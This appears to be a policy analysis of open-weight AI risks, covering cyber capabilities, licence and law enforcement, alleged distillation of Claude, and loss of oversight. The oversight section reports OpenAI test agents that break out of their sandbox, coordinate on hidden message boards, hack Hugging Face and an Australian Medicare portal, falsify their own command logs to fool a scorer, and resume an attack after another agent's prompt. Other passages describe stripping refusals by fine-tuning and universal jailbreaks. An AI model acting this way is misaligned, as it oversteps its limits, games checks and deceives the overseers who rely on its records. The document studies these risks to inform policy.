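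An assessment of an open model on the day of its release may underestimate what others can later make of it. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 "uses the same base model as GLM-5.2" and that every gain came from further training. Anybody with GLM-5.2's weights, which have been public since June, could in principle have attempted the same. Success evidently takes more skill, data or money than OpenAI put into a 2025 test, when it trained gpt-oss for hacking and gained little.

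### When the same ability favours defenders

A model that finds software flaws for attackers can also find them for the software's maintainers, who have to find a flaw before they can repair it. Fasano and colleagues report that the trusted organisations to which Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute used frontier models to look for mistakes in the set-up of its own computer systems.

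Defenders have some natural advantages. They have the source code of their own programs and can test them as often as they like without having to hide. Each fix protects every user who installs it. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI considers this overstated. He points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

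Which of them is right depends mostly on how fast security fixes reach the machines. Web browsers update themselves, so a fix protects most users within days or weeks. Industrial equipment takes much longer to update. Tim Conway of the SANS Institute describes it as infrastructure "that can't simply be rebooted or patched on the fly". Stopping a computer that controls a generator may mean stopping the generator, and the maker of an old controller may no longer produce fixes for it. In SecureWorld's *Alert*, an industry commentator named Gallagher expects cheap open-weight hacking tools to do the most damage to industrial and building systems, including old security cameras and heating controls, because owners rarely update these devices and often don't know they are connected.

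Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in January in software that runs on both hospital office computers and in a water treatment plant. The supplier releases a fix in February. The hospital installs it in March, but the plant has to wait for its yearly maintenance shutdown the following January. If an equally capable open-weight model follows four to seven months after the closed one, as AISI's estimate would suggest, it will appear between May and August. By then the hospital will have had the fix for two to five months, but the plant will remain exposed for another five to eight.

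The plant could be in danger from February, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw that was patched, then build an attack on anyone who has not updated. GLM-5.3-Flash turned published flaws into a working attack in eight hours for about $20. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, expected attacks on known but unpatched flaws to increase, with a risk of large disruptions to infrastructure. When equipment is slow to be updated, defenders who find many flaws at once can therefore increase the risk for a while, unless the supplier helps its customers protect themselves before it publishes the details.

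A plant that can't install a software fix can still separate its control network from its office network, limit who may log in from outside, and keep records that reveal an intruder. An attack takes many steps, and the defender only has to interrupt one of them, so the lack of defenders in AISI's ranges is an important limitation. Staff can also practise running the plant by hand. According to the SANS Institute, Conway wants the teams at Locked Shields to learn how to operate infrastructure through a successful attack as well as how to stop one. These measures require money and trained people, but not a frontier model.

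Open weights help some defenders more than others. Security teams can run an open model on their own machines when they can't send confidential data to an outside company or when a closed model refuses their legitimate work. The maintainer of a small open-source program may get a free check of the code, but Li's figures imply about eleven flaws per project, and someone, often unpaid, has to confirm and repair each one. A small waterworks gains even less, because it doesn't write its own software and would still lack the staff and spare equipment to replace its controllers if a model found more flaws in them.

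## Compliance failure: which safeguards and rules survive download

A hospital might use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in its own software, while a gang uses the same downloaded files to break into the hospital. Only the gang is breaking the law, but this makes no practical difference unless somebody can notice the gang and act. Brammer calls the gang's use of the model a compliance failure.

IST later published two reports on this risk alone. *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 1* (Tkeshelashvili and Saade, 2024) widened the definition beyond safeguards, terms of use and laws to cover government guidance, international norms, technical standards and a company's own policies, including confidential ones. It traces failures to a breakdown between regulators, the "builders" who develop models and the users who deploy them. For instance, a builder can follow all the rules while its users get round them.

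Under the wide definition, a company with few policies has few that it can violate. The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, so Z.ai could not have violated one. It is therefore more useful to ask which rules apply to a model and whether anyone can enforce them.

Technical safeguards limit what a model will do. Contract terms are promises a user makes to the developer by accepting a licence or terms of service. Laws bind people whether or not they have accepted any terms.

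| Rule | Model | Who can detect a breach | Who can act | What the action achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safeguards | Hosted by its developer | The developer, from its records | The developer | Corrects the weakness for all users |
| Technical safeguards | Downloaded | Often only the person who removed them | Nobody, for that copy | A corrected version, which attackers can ignore |
| Contract terms | Hosted by its developer | The developer | The developer | Closes the account, though the user may open another |
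| Contract terms | Downloaded | The developer, if the user trades openly | The developer, through a court | Payment or an order to stop, but the copy still works |
| Law | Hosted by its developer | Victims, police and regulators, with help from the developer's records | Police, regulators and courts | Punishes the user and can shut down the service |
| Law | Downloaded | Victims, police and regulators, usually without such records | Police, regulators and courts | Punishes the user and can remove public copies, but not private ones |

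### Safeguards that are harder to remove

Trained refusals are cheap to remove from downloaded weights, as researchers showed with Llama 2 and GLM-5.3, and some attackers don't need to remove them. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking and in biology with possible harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Downloading does not explain all of this difference, since Z.ai could have trained its model to refuse more.

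Hosted models have weak safeguards too. The non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that work for many harmful requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, both companies can block a jailbreak once they know about it.

Companies that run a downloaded model can add their own filter. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A school that runs an open chatbot could use it to screen the answers pupils see. A criminal will leave it out, so add-on filters make legitimate products safer but do little to prevent deliberate misuse.

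A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Refusal training teaches a model not to use knowledge it still has, so a little further training can make that knowledge accessible again, whereas a model that never read the material would first have to learn it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered texts relevant to biological threats out of the training data, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest, and then fine-tuned them on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and they showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

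The result is encouraging, but such a model isn't necessarily safe to release. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance by a search tool. The attack also took little computing power. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about nine hours on one NVIDIA H100 processor. A determined attacker could train for much longer, and might find it harder to collect suitable text than to pay for the processor. It is also unclear how well the method works for frontier models, which may be able to infer some of the missing facts from the biology in their training data.

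Filtering training data probably suits biology better than hacking. A developer can remove specialised papers on dangerous viruses and keep most medical material, but a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs has already learned much of what it needs to exploit them. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't help with models that people have already downloaded.

### What a licence can enforce

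Contract terms matter less after a download, partly because many licences impose few restrictions. Mistral 7B has a permissive licence, so a fraudster who writes scam messages with it breaks the law but probably not the licence. Kimi K3's licence does require large companies that sell access to the model to have a separate agreement with Moonshot.

Moonshot has a realistic chance of enforcing that clause. A company that sells access to K3 has to advertise it, so Moonshot can find out, and the company has money and a reputation to lose in court. An anonymous scammer doesn't advertise and has little to fear from a licence dispute. Licences for open models therefore protect the developer's income better than they protect the public.

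A gated download gives the developer a list of names, but the list is only useful until somebody leaks the files. People who got Meta's LLaMA from the 2023 leak had never accepted Meta's terms. Meta could have relied on copyright instead, but lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers model weights.

### How three companies allegedly copied Claude

A dispute in early 2026 is a good test of Brammer's low grade for compliance failure behind an API. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities.

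Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one. A company writes many prompts, collects the stronger model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's answers, then train on the grades. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic objects to outsiders distilling Claude in breach of its terms, and it doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

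| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

According to Anthropic, the companies got round its restrictions by using commercial resellers, which spread requests over large networks of fake accounts and replaced any account that Anthropic banned. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the requests for copying with those of ordinary customers. Across the three campaigns, accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, and it looked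 suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of accounts.

Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and other technical signs. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax while the copying was still under way. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

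None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the allegation. Anthropic's post describes the evidence but does not include the underlying records, so readers cannot check the attribution. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and uses the case to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Anthropic says the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, but it counts exchanges and does not measure how much the copying improved any model.

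In its post, Anthropic alleged that the companies had breached its terms of service and regional restrictions, not that they had violated "corporate law", as Fortune (2026) reported. Such a breach would be a failure of contract terms, whether or not it also broke a law.

If the allegation is broadly true, "low" is the wrong grade for this kind of failure. Anthropic could detect the copying, which it could not have done with a downloaded model, and close the accounts. But it could not keep the companies out for long or take back 16 million answers. No one knows how many similar campaigns have gone unnoticed. "Medium", Brammer's grade for a gated download, seems fairer for copying through an API. A lower grade is still reasonable for misuse such as a hacking campaign, where closing an account can interrupt an attack before it succeeds.

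The case also weakens the separation between closed and open models. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so if Anthropic is right, anyone may now be able to download some of what Moonshot learned from Claude. Anthropic argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible because a company that wants useful answers has no reason to collect refusals, but it could still train its model to refuse afterwards.

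Anthropic responded by using software to look for coordinated accounts, tightening identity checks for the account types that copiers exploited most often, and sharing technical clues with other AI companies and cloud providers. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. All of these measures depend on Claude staying on servers that Anthropic or its partners control.

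### Where the law can still act

Brammer gives fully open models a high grade for compliance failure because users can spread them "beyond the jurisdiction of any enforcement authority". This is too strong. A fraudster in Lyon who runs a downloaded model is still breaking French law. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission declared in 2024 that AI-generated voices in robocalls are illegal, whichever model produces them. Enforcement is difficult because a caller who runs a downloaded model leaves no records with its developer and is therefore harder to find.

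A rule can affect every future copy of a model only if it applies to the developer before release. At that point, a government can require tests, demand stronger safeguards or forbid the release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, compared the EU, the United States, China and the United Kingdom and found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly.

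**Hosting sites.** Most people get open models from a few large sites such as Hugging Face. A court or regulator can order such a site to remove a model, which makes it harder for casual users to find. The order doesn't affect copies that people already have, and anyone with a copy can upload it to a site in another country. Even Kimi K3, which is very large for a model at 1.56 terabytes, fits on an ordinary external hard disk.

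Most users of the largest open models rent processors, so governments could require cloud providers to check their customers' identities and respond to reports of crime. This is one of the few rules that can affect a model after people have downloaded it. It works best for the largest models, because small ones can run on a personal computer without a cloud provider. Even with large models, a provider that rents out bare processors may not know which model a customer is running, and a customer can use a provider abroad.

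**Businesses that deploy the model.** A company that uses a model to screen job applicants is easy to find and has assets to lose. Tkeshelashvili and Saade mention the tutoring company iTutor, which settled a US discrimination case in 2023 over software that allegedly rejected applicants automatically, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI, which European regulators had fined a total of about $110 million for privacy violations. Neither case depended on whether anyone could download a model.

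IST's advice is also most useful to businesses. In *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 2*, Tkeshelashvili and Saade (2025) list 39 measures against compliance failure, 22 technical and 17 on policy. Their nine main recommendations include staff training, cybersecurity controls, risk assessments and documentation of models and data. They argue that compliance can pay for itself, partly by avoiding penalties, and note that four fines under EU data protection law in December 2024 totalled a quarter of a billion euros.

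A hospital or bank could apply most of this to a model it has downloaded. But none of the nine recommendations covers copies that a developer no longer controls, and a ransomware gang is unlikely to follow them. After release, the law is therefore fairly effective against careless or discriminatory businesses, but much less effective against people who already hide from the police.

### The European Union's AI Act

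The EU has gone furthest in regulating the developer. The final AI Act gives the most powerful open-source models very few exemptions, although Brammer wrote in December 2023 that the agreed law gave open-source models broad ones. The Act applies to "general-purpose AI models", roughly the same as foundation models. Their providers must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data.

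A provider is exempt from the first two duties if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. This exemption does not apply to a model with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Providers of these models, open or closed, must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

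The threshold is a crude measure of danger. A common estimate of training compute multiplies the parameters used for each token by the number of training tokens, and by six. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. V3 was the basis for R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. An efficient developer can therefore build a very capable open model without triggering the presumption. The Commission would then have to step in itself.

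An open-weight model isn't automatically open-source under the Act. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require separate commercial agreements for particular uses or restrict users above a certain size. Kimi K3's licence would probably be excluded because of its clause on large companies that sell access, so Moonshot would have to provide the full documentation even if K3 posed no systemic risk.

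The Act applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, as Tkeshelashvili and Saade point out. From August 2026 the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawing a hosted model stops the service. If a model has been downloaded, the provider can take down its own files and ask others to do the same, but it can't recall copies from people it can't identify. A fine may make the developer more careful with its next model if it does enough business in Europe for the penalty to matter.

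### American proposals for testing, export controls and bans

The US government reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk under a voluntary framework. The Next Web reports that the framework so far does not cover open-source models. Review before release matters most for these models, since a developer can still correct a closed model after release if the reviewers miss something. The reviews may still provide the early warning about open models that NTIA wanted.

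Some officials wanted to go further with Chinese models. According to Tech Policy Press, they suggested export controls and other restrictions in retaliation for the alleged distillation of American models. Lawfare mentions making companies liable for hosting Chinese models and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying sanctions are "on the table".

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations answered with a letter against broad restrictions. In the letter, published by Microsoft (2026), they ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is sensible for a hosted service, which the developer can change once harm appears, but much riskier for open weights, because the people causing the harm already have the model by the time somebody demonstrates it. The standard works better if evidence of harm from one model, including a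 closed one, can justify restrictions on the next.

Anthropic and Nvidia, though on opposite sides of the debate, both reject a general ban on open-weight models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that both want regulators to focus on specific risks and misuse. Critics had accused Anthropic of supporting a ban, according to the blog post *Responsibility follows control*, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied it. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported mandatory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The article in Tech Policy Press also rejects a ban but argues that developers of open models should have the same duty to reduce risk as everyone else.

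Export controls work poorly for open models. They restrict what leaves a country, but the files for Kimi K3 come from Moonshot, a Chinese company, and are already available worldwide. The United States could restrict what American companies supply to Moonshot, such as chips or cloud services, but that would at most slow down later models. Export controls would also require American developers to check who receives each copy. According to Just Security, that would destroy the core of open access while doing little about misuse within the United States. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that controlled exports of some closed models' weights but exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

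Hosted models, by contrast, can be switched off after release. After the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Claude models in June 2026, Anthropic disabled them for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). No similar order could have switched off K3. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints.

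Suppose the United States banned K3 anyway. Hugging Face would remove the files, American cloud companies would stop selling access, and banks and hospitals would switch to another model within weeks. A gang that already had the files could keep using them, and one that didn't could download them from a foreign site and run them on rented processors abroad, though this would take some time and expose it to the foreign provider. The ban would mainly affect lawful users, and police would have to search private computers to enforce it against anyone else.

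A ban would be more useful before release, because if it stopped an American developer from publishing a dangerous model, there would be no copies in circulation. But it would not bind developers in China, who produce many of the best open models, and a ban on using their models would have other drawbacks. Brookings expects bans to weaken the incentive to innovate and to invite retaliation, and compares them to the high US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices. These drawbacks might be acceptable if a ban kept a weapon-making ability out of circulation, but they are hard to justify for a model that people abroad can go on using.

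### China's position

An American ban cannot stop Chinese developers from releasing model weights, but China could, because they are within its reach. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the Chinese government certainly has the means to do so. He infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Officials did not prevent the release of GLM-5.3 later in August either.

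Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness" in a speech in July 2026, but he also called for security, controllability and better measures against loss of control. Webster therefore thinks the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them, though some observers took the call for openness as a firm commitment to open weights. Open models bring China attention, customers for its cloud companies and a way to undercut expensive American services. They also suit developers that lack the chips to serve every user themselves.

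Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end the open releases. Someone in China could in theory run an uncensored model at home, but the most capable ones can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and reaching a large audience means using platforms that check identities and monitor what people write. Chinese rules for hosted AI services are unusually well developed, though according to The Next Web, Webster has observed that they focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse.

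He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to prompt a change of policy. When he wrote, American and British government testers had recently found that Kimi K3's hacking abilities were well behind the frontier. CAISI's later finding that GLM-5.3 was only about four months behind gives Chinese officials more reason to worry, since a criminal can use the model against a Chinese company as easily as against an American one.

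China's control ends at its borders, however, and even the political restrictions trained into Chinese models can be removed abroad. In 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. If Beijing stopped open releases, people could still use and improve the Chinese models they had already downloaded. They would get no new ones from China, which would give defenders more time to prepare unless developers elsewhere released something better.

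## Loss of human oversight

Laws and licences work by holding people responsible, but a model can also do harm that nobody intended. In the summer of 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into computer systems that no one had told them to attack. An agent is a model that works in a loop, using tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out a task with little or no help. Brammer's category of "taking the human out of the loop" covers break-ins like these and much more ordinary events, such as an office letting a chatbot make its decisions.

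### Four meanings of lost oversight

**A user lets a model decide without checking it.** A council might let a model reject benefit claims automatically, or a bank might let one approve loans. Brammer mentions the University of California, Berkeley's model Gorilla, which can operate other software without a person approving each step. Broader access increases this risk because some of the extra users will skip the checks. The depth of access matters much less, since a council can automate its decisions just as easily with a hosted model. The developer of a hosted model can forbid certain automated decisions in its terms, but it usually can't tell whether a clerk reads an answer before acting on it.

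**A model acts beyond its instructions.** A programmer might ask an agent to fix software that fails a test, and the agent might delete the test instead. This tendency comes from training, so every copy of the model has it. Wider access means it can cause trouble in more places. Downloaded copies also run without the protections that the developer operates around the model.

**A model copies or improves itself.** To copy itself, a model needs its own weights and a computer that can run them. To improve itself, it would have to retrain those weights, or build a better successor, without anyone's approval. Publishing the weights makes copying easier, because the model no longer has to get them out of a guarded server.

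**The developer can no longer observe or stop a model once someone has downloaded it.** The people who run a downloaded copy can still supervise it. For example, a hospital can record what its copy does, restrict the tools it may use and switch it off. But nobody can watch or switch off all the copies at once.

### IST's argument

Brammer argues that oversight depends first on what a developer intends a model to do and how the developer designs it. For example, a developer can make an agent ask for approval before it spends money. Anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it, or change the software around it, so that it no longer asks. Brammer therefore rates the risk as low while the developer runs the model, and as higher with each wider form of download.

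The working group graded this row on its own judgement, without studying real cases. Brammer cited a 2023 experiment in which a model deceived its users without being instructed to, but the experiment took place in a simulation.

Her point about downloads is sound, since nobody needs permission to remove a check from software on their own machine. The low grade for closed models also assumes that a developer able to oversee its model will do so, but OpenAI did not in two incidents in 2026.

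### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the incident to a research model that only OpenAI staff could use, which is level 0, the most closed, on IST's scale.

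OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The agents could install software from an internal store called Artifactory, which had its own connection to the internet. During training in May, agents found they could leave messages for one another in this store and make it send requests to the internet for them.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
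|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message in the store | Did not respond |
| Late May | Reached the internet through the store | One team saw messages and internet access, but the leaders of the later security response did not know their significance |
| 26 June | Gained an administrator's powers over the store | Did not respond |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Closed one route, rebuilt the store and resumed testing |
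| 8 July | Set up a new message board and got back onto the internet | Did not notice |
| 10–12 July | Found login credentials for Hugging Face and broke into its servers | Did not notice |
| 13–19 July | Broke into OpenAI's own research network | Received an alert on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers by using previously unknown flaws in the site's software and 14 sets of credentials that its users had accidentally exposed. They obtained a limited amount of private data.

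METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best outside account. Two staff members from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, worked on it with a researcher from Redwood Research. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

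Impossible tasks were a major cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and some of these had no valid solution. The 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents looked for a way to cheat. They soon worked out how to generate the flags, but they had read that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly a search for information about this scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved any agent's result.

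Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. One stopped for this reason, but resumed when another agent posted the word "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part. The same model could therefore behave well or badly depending on what it had just read, so it is hard to predict from a few tests how thousands of copies will behave together.

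The agents also tampered with the records that people would use to check their work. They expected the scorer to read these records, so they developed a way to make them show a different command from the one they had run. METR found small false entries in about 7 per cent of the records it examined. A developer that relies on an agent's own record to supervise it could miss such changes.

METR's figures are approximate. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and had too much material to read, so it left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR says the report discloses any other removal that was important to its conclusions. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's account matches METR's on the main events, but it drew partly on METR's work and so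 does not fully confirm it.

The agents may have used other message boards outside the company. Fortune (2026) describes a report by the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, that OpenAI's agents spent about two months exchanging tips on a little-used German programming wiki. The researchers attributed more than 15,000 edits to AI agents. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent used a backup page to post a way around the deletions. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but this is weak evidence on its own because anyone can choose such a name.

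### The Medicare portal

Three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent got into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test, a task that did not call for hacking.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that the government gave to parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service's server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened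 patients' records or other personal information.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell the Australian authorities until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It emailed a public inbox for security tips, where staff found the message the next day. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and admitted that it should have informed those affected much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and that agents from Anthropic have also hacked other organisations' websites.

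### Safeguards that developers left off

In both incidents, OpenAI ran its agents without the full safeguards it applies to its public models. Developers have a reason to do this in hacking tests, because they need to know how dangerous a model can be, and a model that refuses to hack reveals little about its hacking skills. But some of the missing safeguards would have monitored the agents without making them less capable.

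OpenAI later measured how much difference its safeguards would have made. With the standing instructions and control software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also has software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not been running it on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had already used knowledge of the attack to refine its monitoring.

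If these results are even roughly right, a model that only the developer's staff can use may sometimes be more dangerous than the same model offered to the public through an API. Brammer's grades do not allow for this, because she assumes that control is strongest when access is narrowest.

The results also matter for open models. Standing instructions, control software and monitoring run outside the model, so a person who downloads the weights does not automatically get them. The developer can publish its control software, but each operator has to install it, pay for the monitoring and have someone available to answer the alerts. A large bank might manage that, but many smaller organisations would probably run the agent with its default settings.

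### What only the developer could do

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it could act on every copy of its research model. It stopped the tests, locked away the model's weights and delayed further training. It now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

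OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach while reviewing records of billions of past runs. Information Age reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which agents did things nobody intended. OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email.

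Nobody could search the records of every copy of a downloaded model for incidents in which it broke out of its task. Suppose this happens once in a million runs, and 1,000 organisations each run their own copy 10,000 times a year. Together they would have about ten incidents a year. Most of the organisations would never see one, and one that did might take it for a fluke or prefer not to mention it. A developer that hosted the model for all of them would have all ten incidents in its own records and be much more likely to recognise the pattern.

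Stopping the model would be just as hard. If Moonshot discovered that Kimi K3 behaved like OpenAI's research model, it could correct only the version it hosts. Careful operators elsewhere would probably switch to the corrected version, but they would also be the most likely to have supervised the old version properly.

These advantages only help if the developer notices the problem. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alarm went off. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say that by the time OpenAI noticed, Hugging Face had long since contained the attack and the FBI knew about it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. Hugging Face's own defences therefore ended the attack, and they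 would have worked the same way against a downloaded model.

Better sandboxes will help, but researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) do not expect security measures alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents. Unlike a sandbox, this training is part of the weights, so every user of an open model could receive it. Users could remove it by fine-tuning, but someone who merely runs an agent carelessly has no reason to do so. The training therefore protects better against accidents with open models than against deliberate misuse.

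Large developers are also the most likely to run tens of thousands of agents at once, which few people with a downloaded model can currently afford, but that could change. OpenAI warns that many other models, including open ones, will soon have abilities comparable to those of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI has an interest in giving this warning because it sells access to closed models, but CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was only about four months behind the leading American models in cybersecurity supports it.

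### Could a model copy itself?

A model that copied itself to other computers would be much harder to stop than the agents in the July attack. OpenAI could end that attack by shutting down its own machines, but doing so would not stop copies running elsewhere. In its account, OpenAI does not mention any attempt by the agents to copy their weights.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether models have the abilities that a loss of human oversight would require. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that success rates in these tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. The report brings together two years of government testing, including tests of autonomous behaviour (AISI, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025).

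That is a rapid improvement, but it does not mean a model has a 60 per cent chance of escaping. AISI ran the tests in controlled settings, whereas on the real internet a model would face security staff, identity checks and bills. It would also have to complete a chain of tasks, such as obtaining its weights, paying for a computer, installing itself there and staying undetected. If it had a 60 per cent chance at each of five such tasks, it would complete all five only about 8 per cent of the time. If it could try each task three times, that would rise to about 72 per cent. The chance of escape therefore depends heavily on whether a failed attempt gets the model caught, which a test without real defenders can't measure.

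The tests also measure what a model can do when asked, not whether it would try on its own. The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence about the latter, since the agents collected credentials and access that nobody had asked for, though they did so to pass a test. An agent might also copy itself if more copies would help it finish a task, but that is speculation.

Open weights would remove one of the obstacles to a model copying itself. A closed model has to get its weights past its developer's security, while an open model can download its weights from a public website. The new copy would still need somewhere to run, and a model as large as Kimi K3 needs about a dozen expensive processors. A company that rents them out will want payment and may notice unusual use. Small models can run on an ordinary computer, but they are less likely to be able to manage the other steps in copying themselves.

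Someone who has downloaded a model could also help it spread by fine-tuning it to do so, giving it money and renting its first computer. If a developer hosts the model instead, it can at least look for such attempts and close the account. Brammer's argument is strongest here, because the person removing the checks wants the model to escape. AISI's tests suggest that it deserves more attention than it did in 2023, though no model is known to have spread across the internet in this way.

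### How much of IST's rating stands

Brammer's grade of "low" for closed models was too generous. Her definition covers what the agents that attacked Hugging Face did: they made decisions, deceived their supervisors and acted for days without a person checking. "Medium" seems fairer for a developer that runs capable agents without monitoring them. A hosted model with all its safeguards on may still deserve a "low" grade, depending on how well the developer supervises it, but access levels do not measure supervision.

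The higher grades for downloadable models still make sense, because no one can observe, correct or stop every copy. The grades are not evidence that open models have escaped oversight more often. The best-documented incidents so far involved closed models, partly because OpenAI kept records and invited outsiders to examine them. A similar incident with a downloaded model might never become public.

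The further rise in the grade for fully open models is as hard to justify here as it was for malicious use, and the training data might even help researchers find out why a model misbehaves. The grades also have little bearing on the risk from users who let a model make decisions unchecked, since they can do that at any level of access from a query API upwards.

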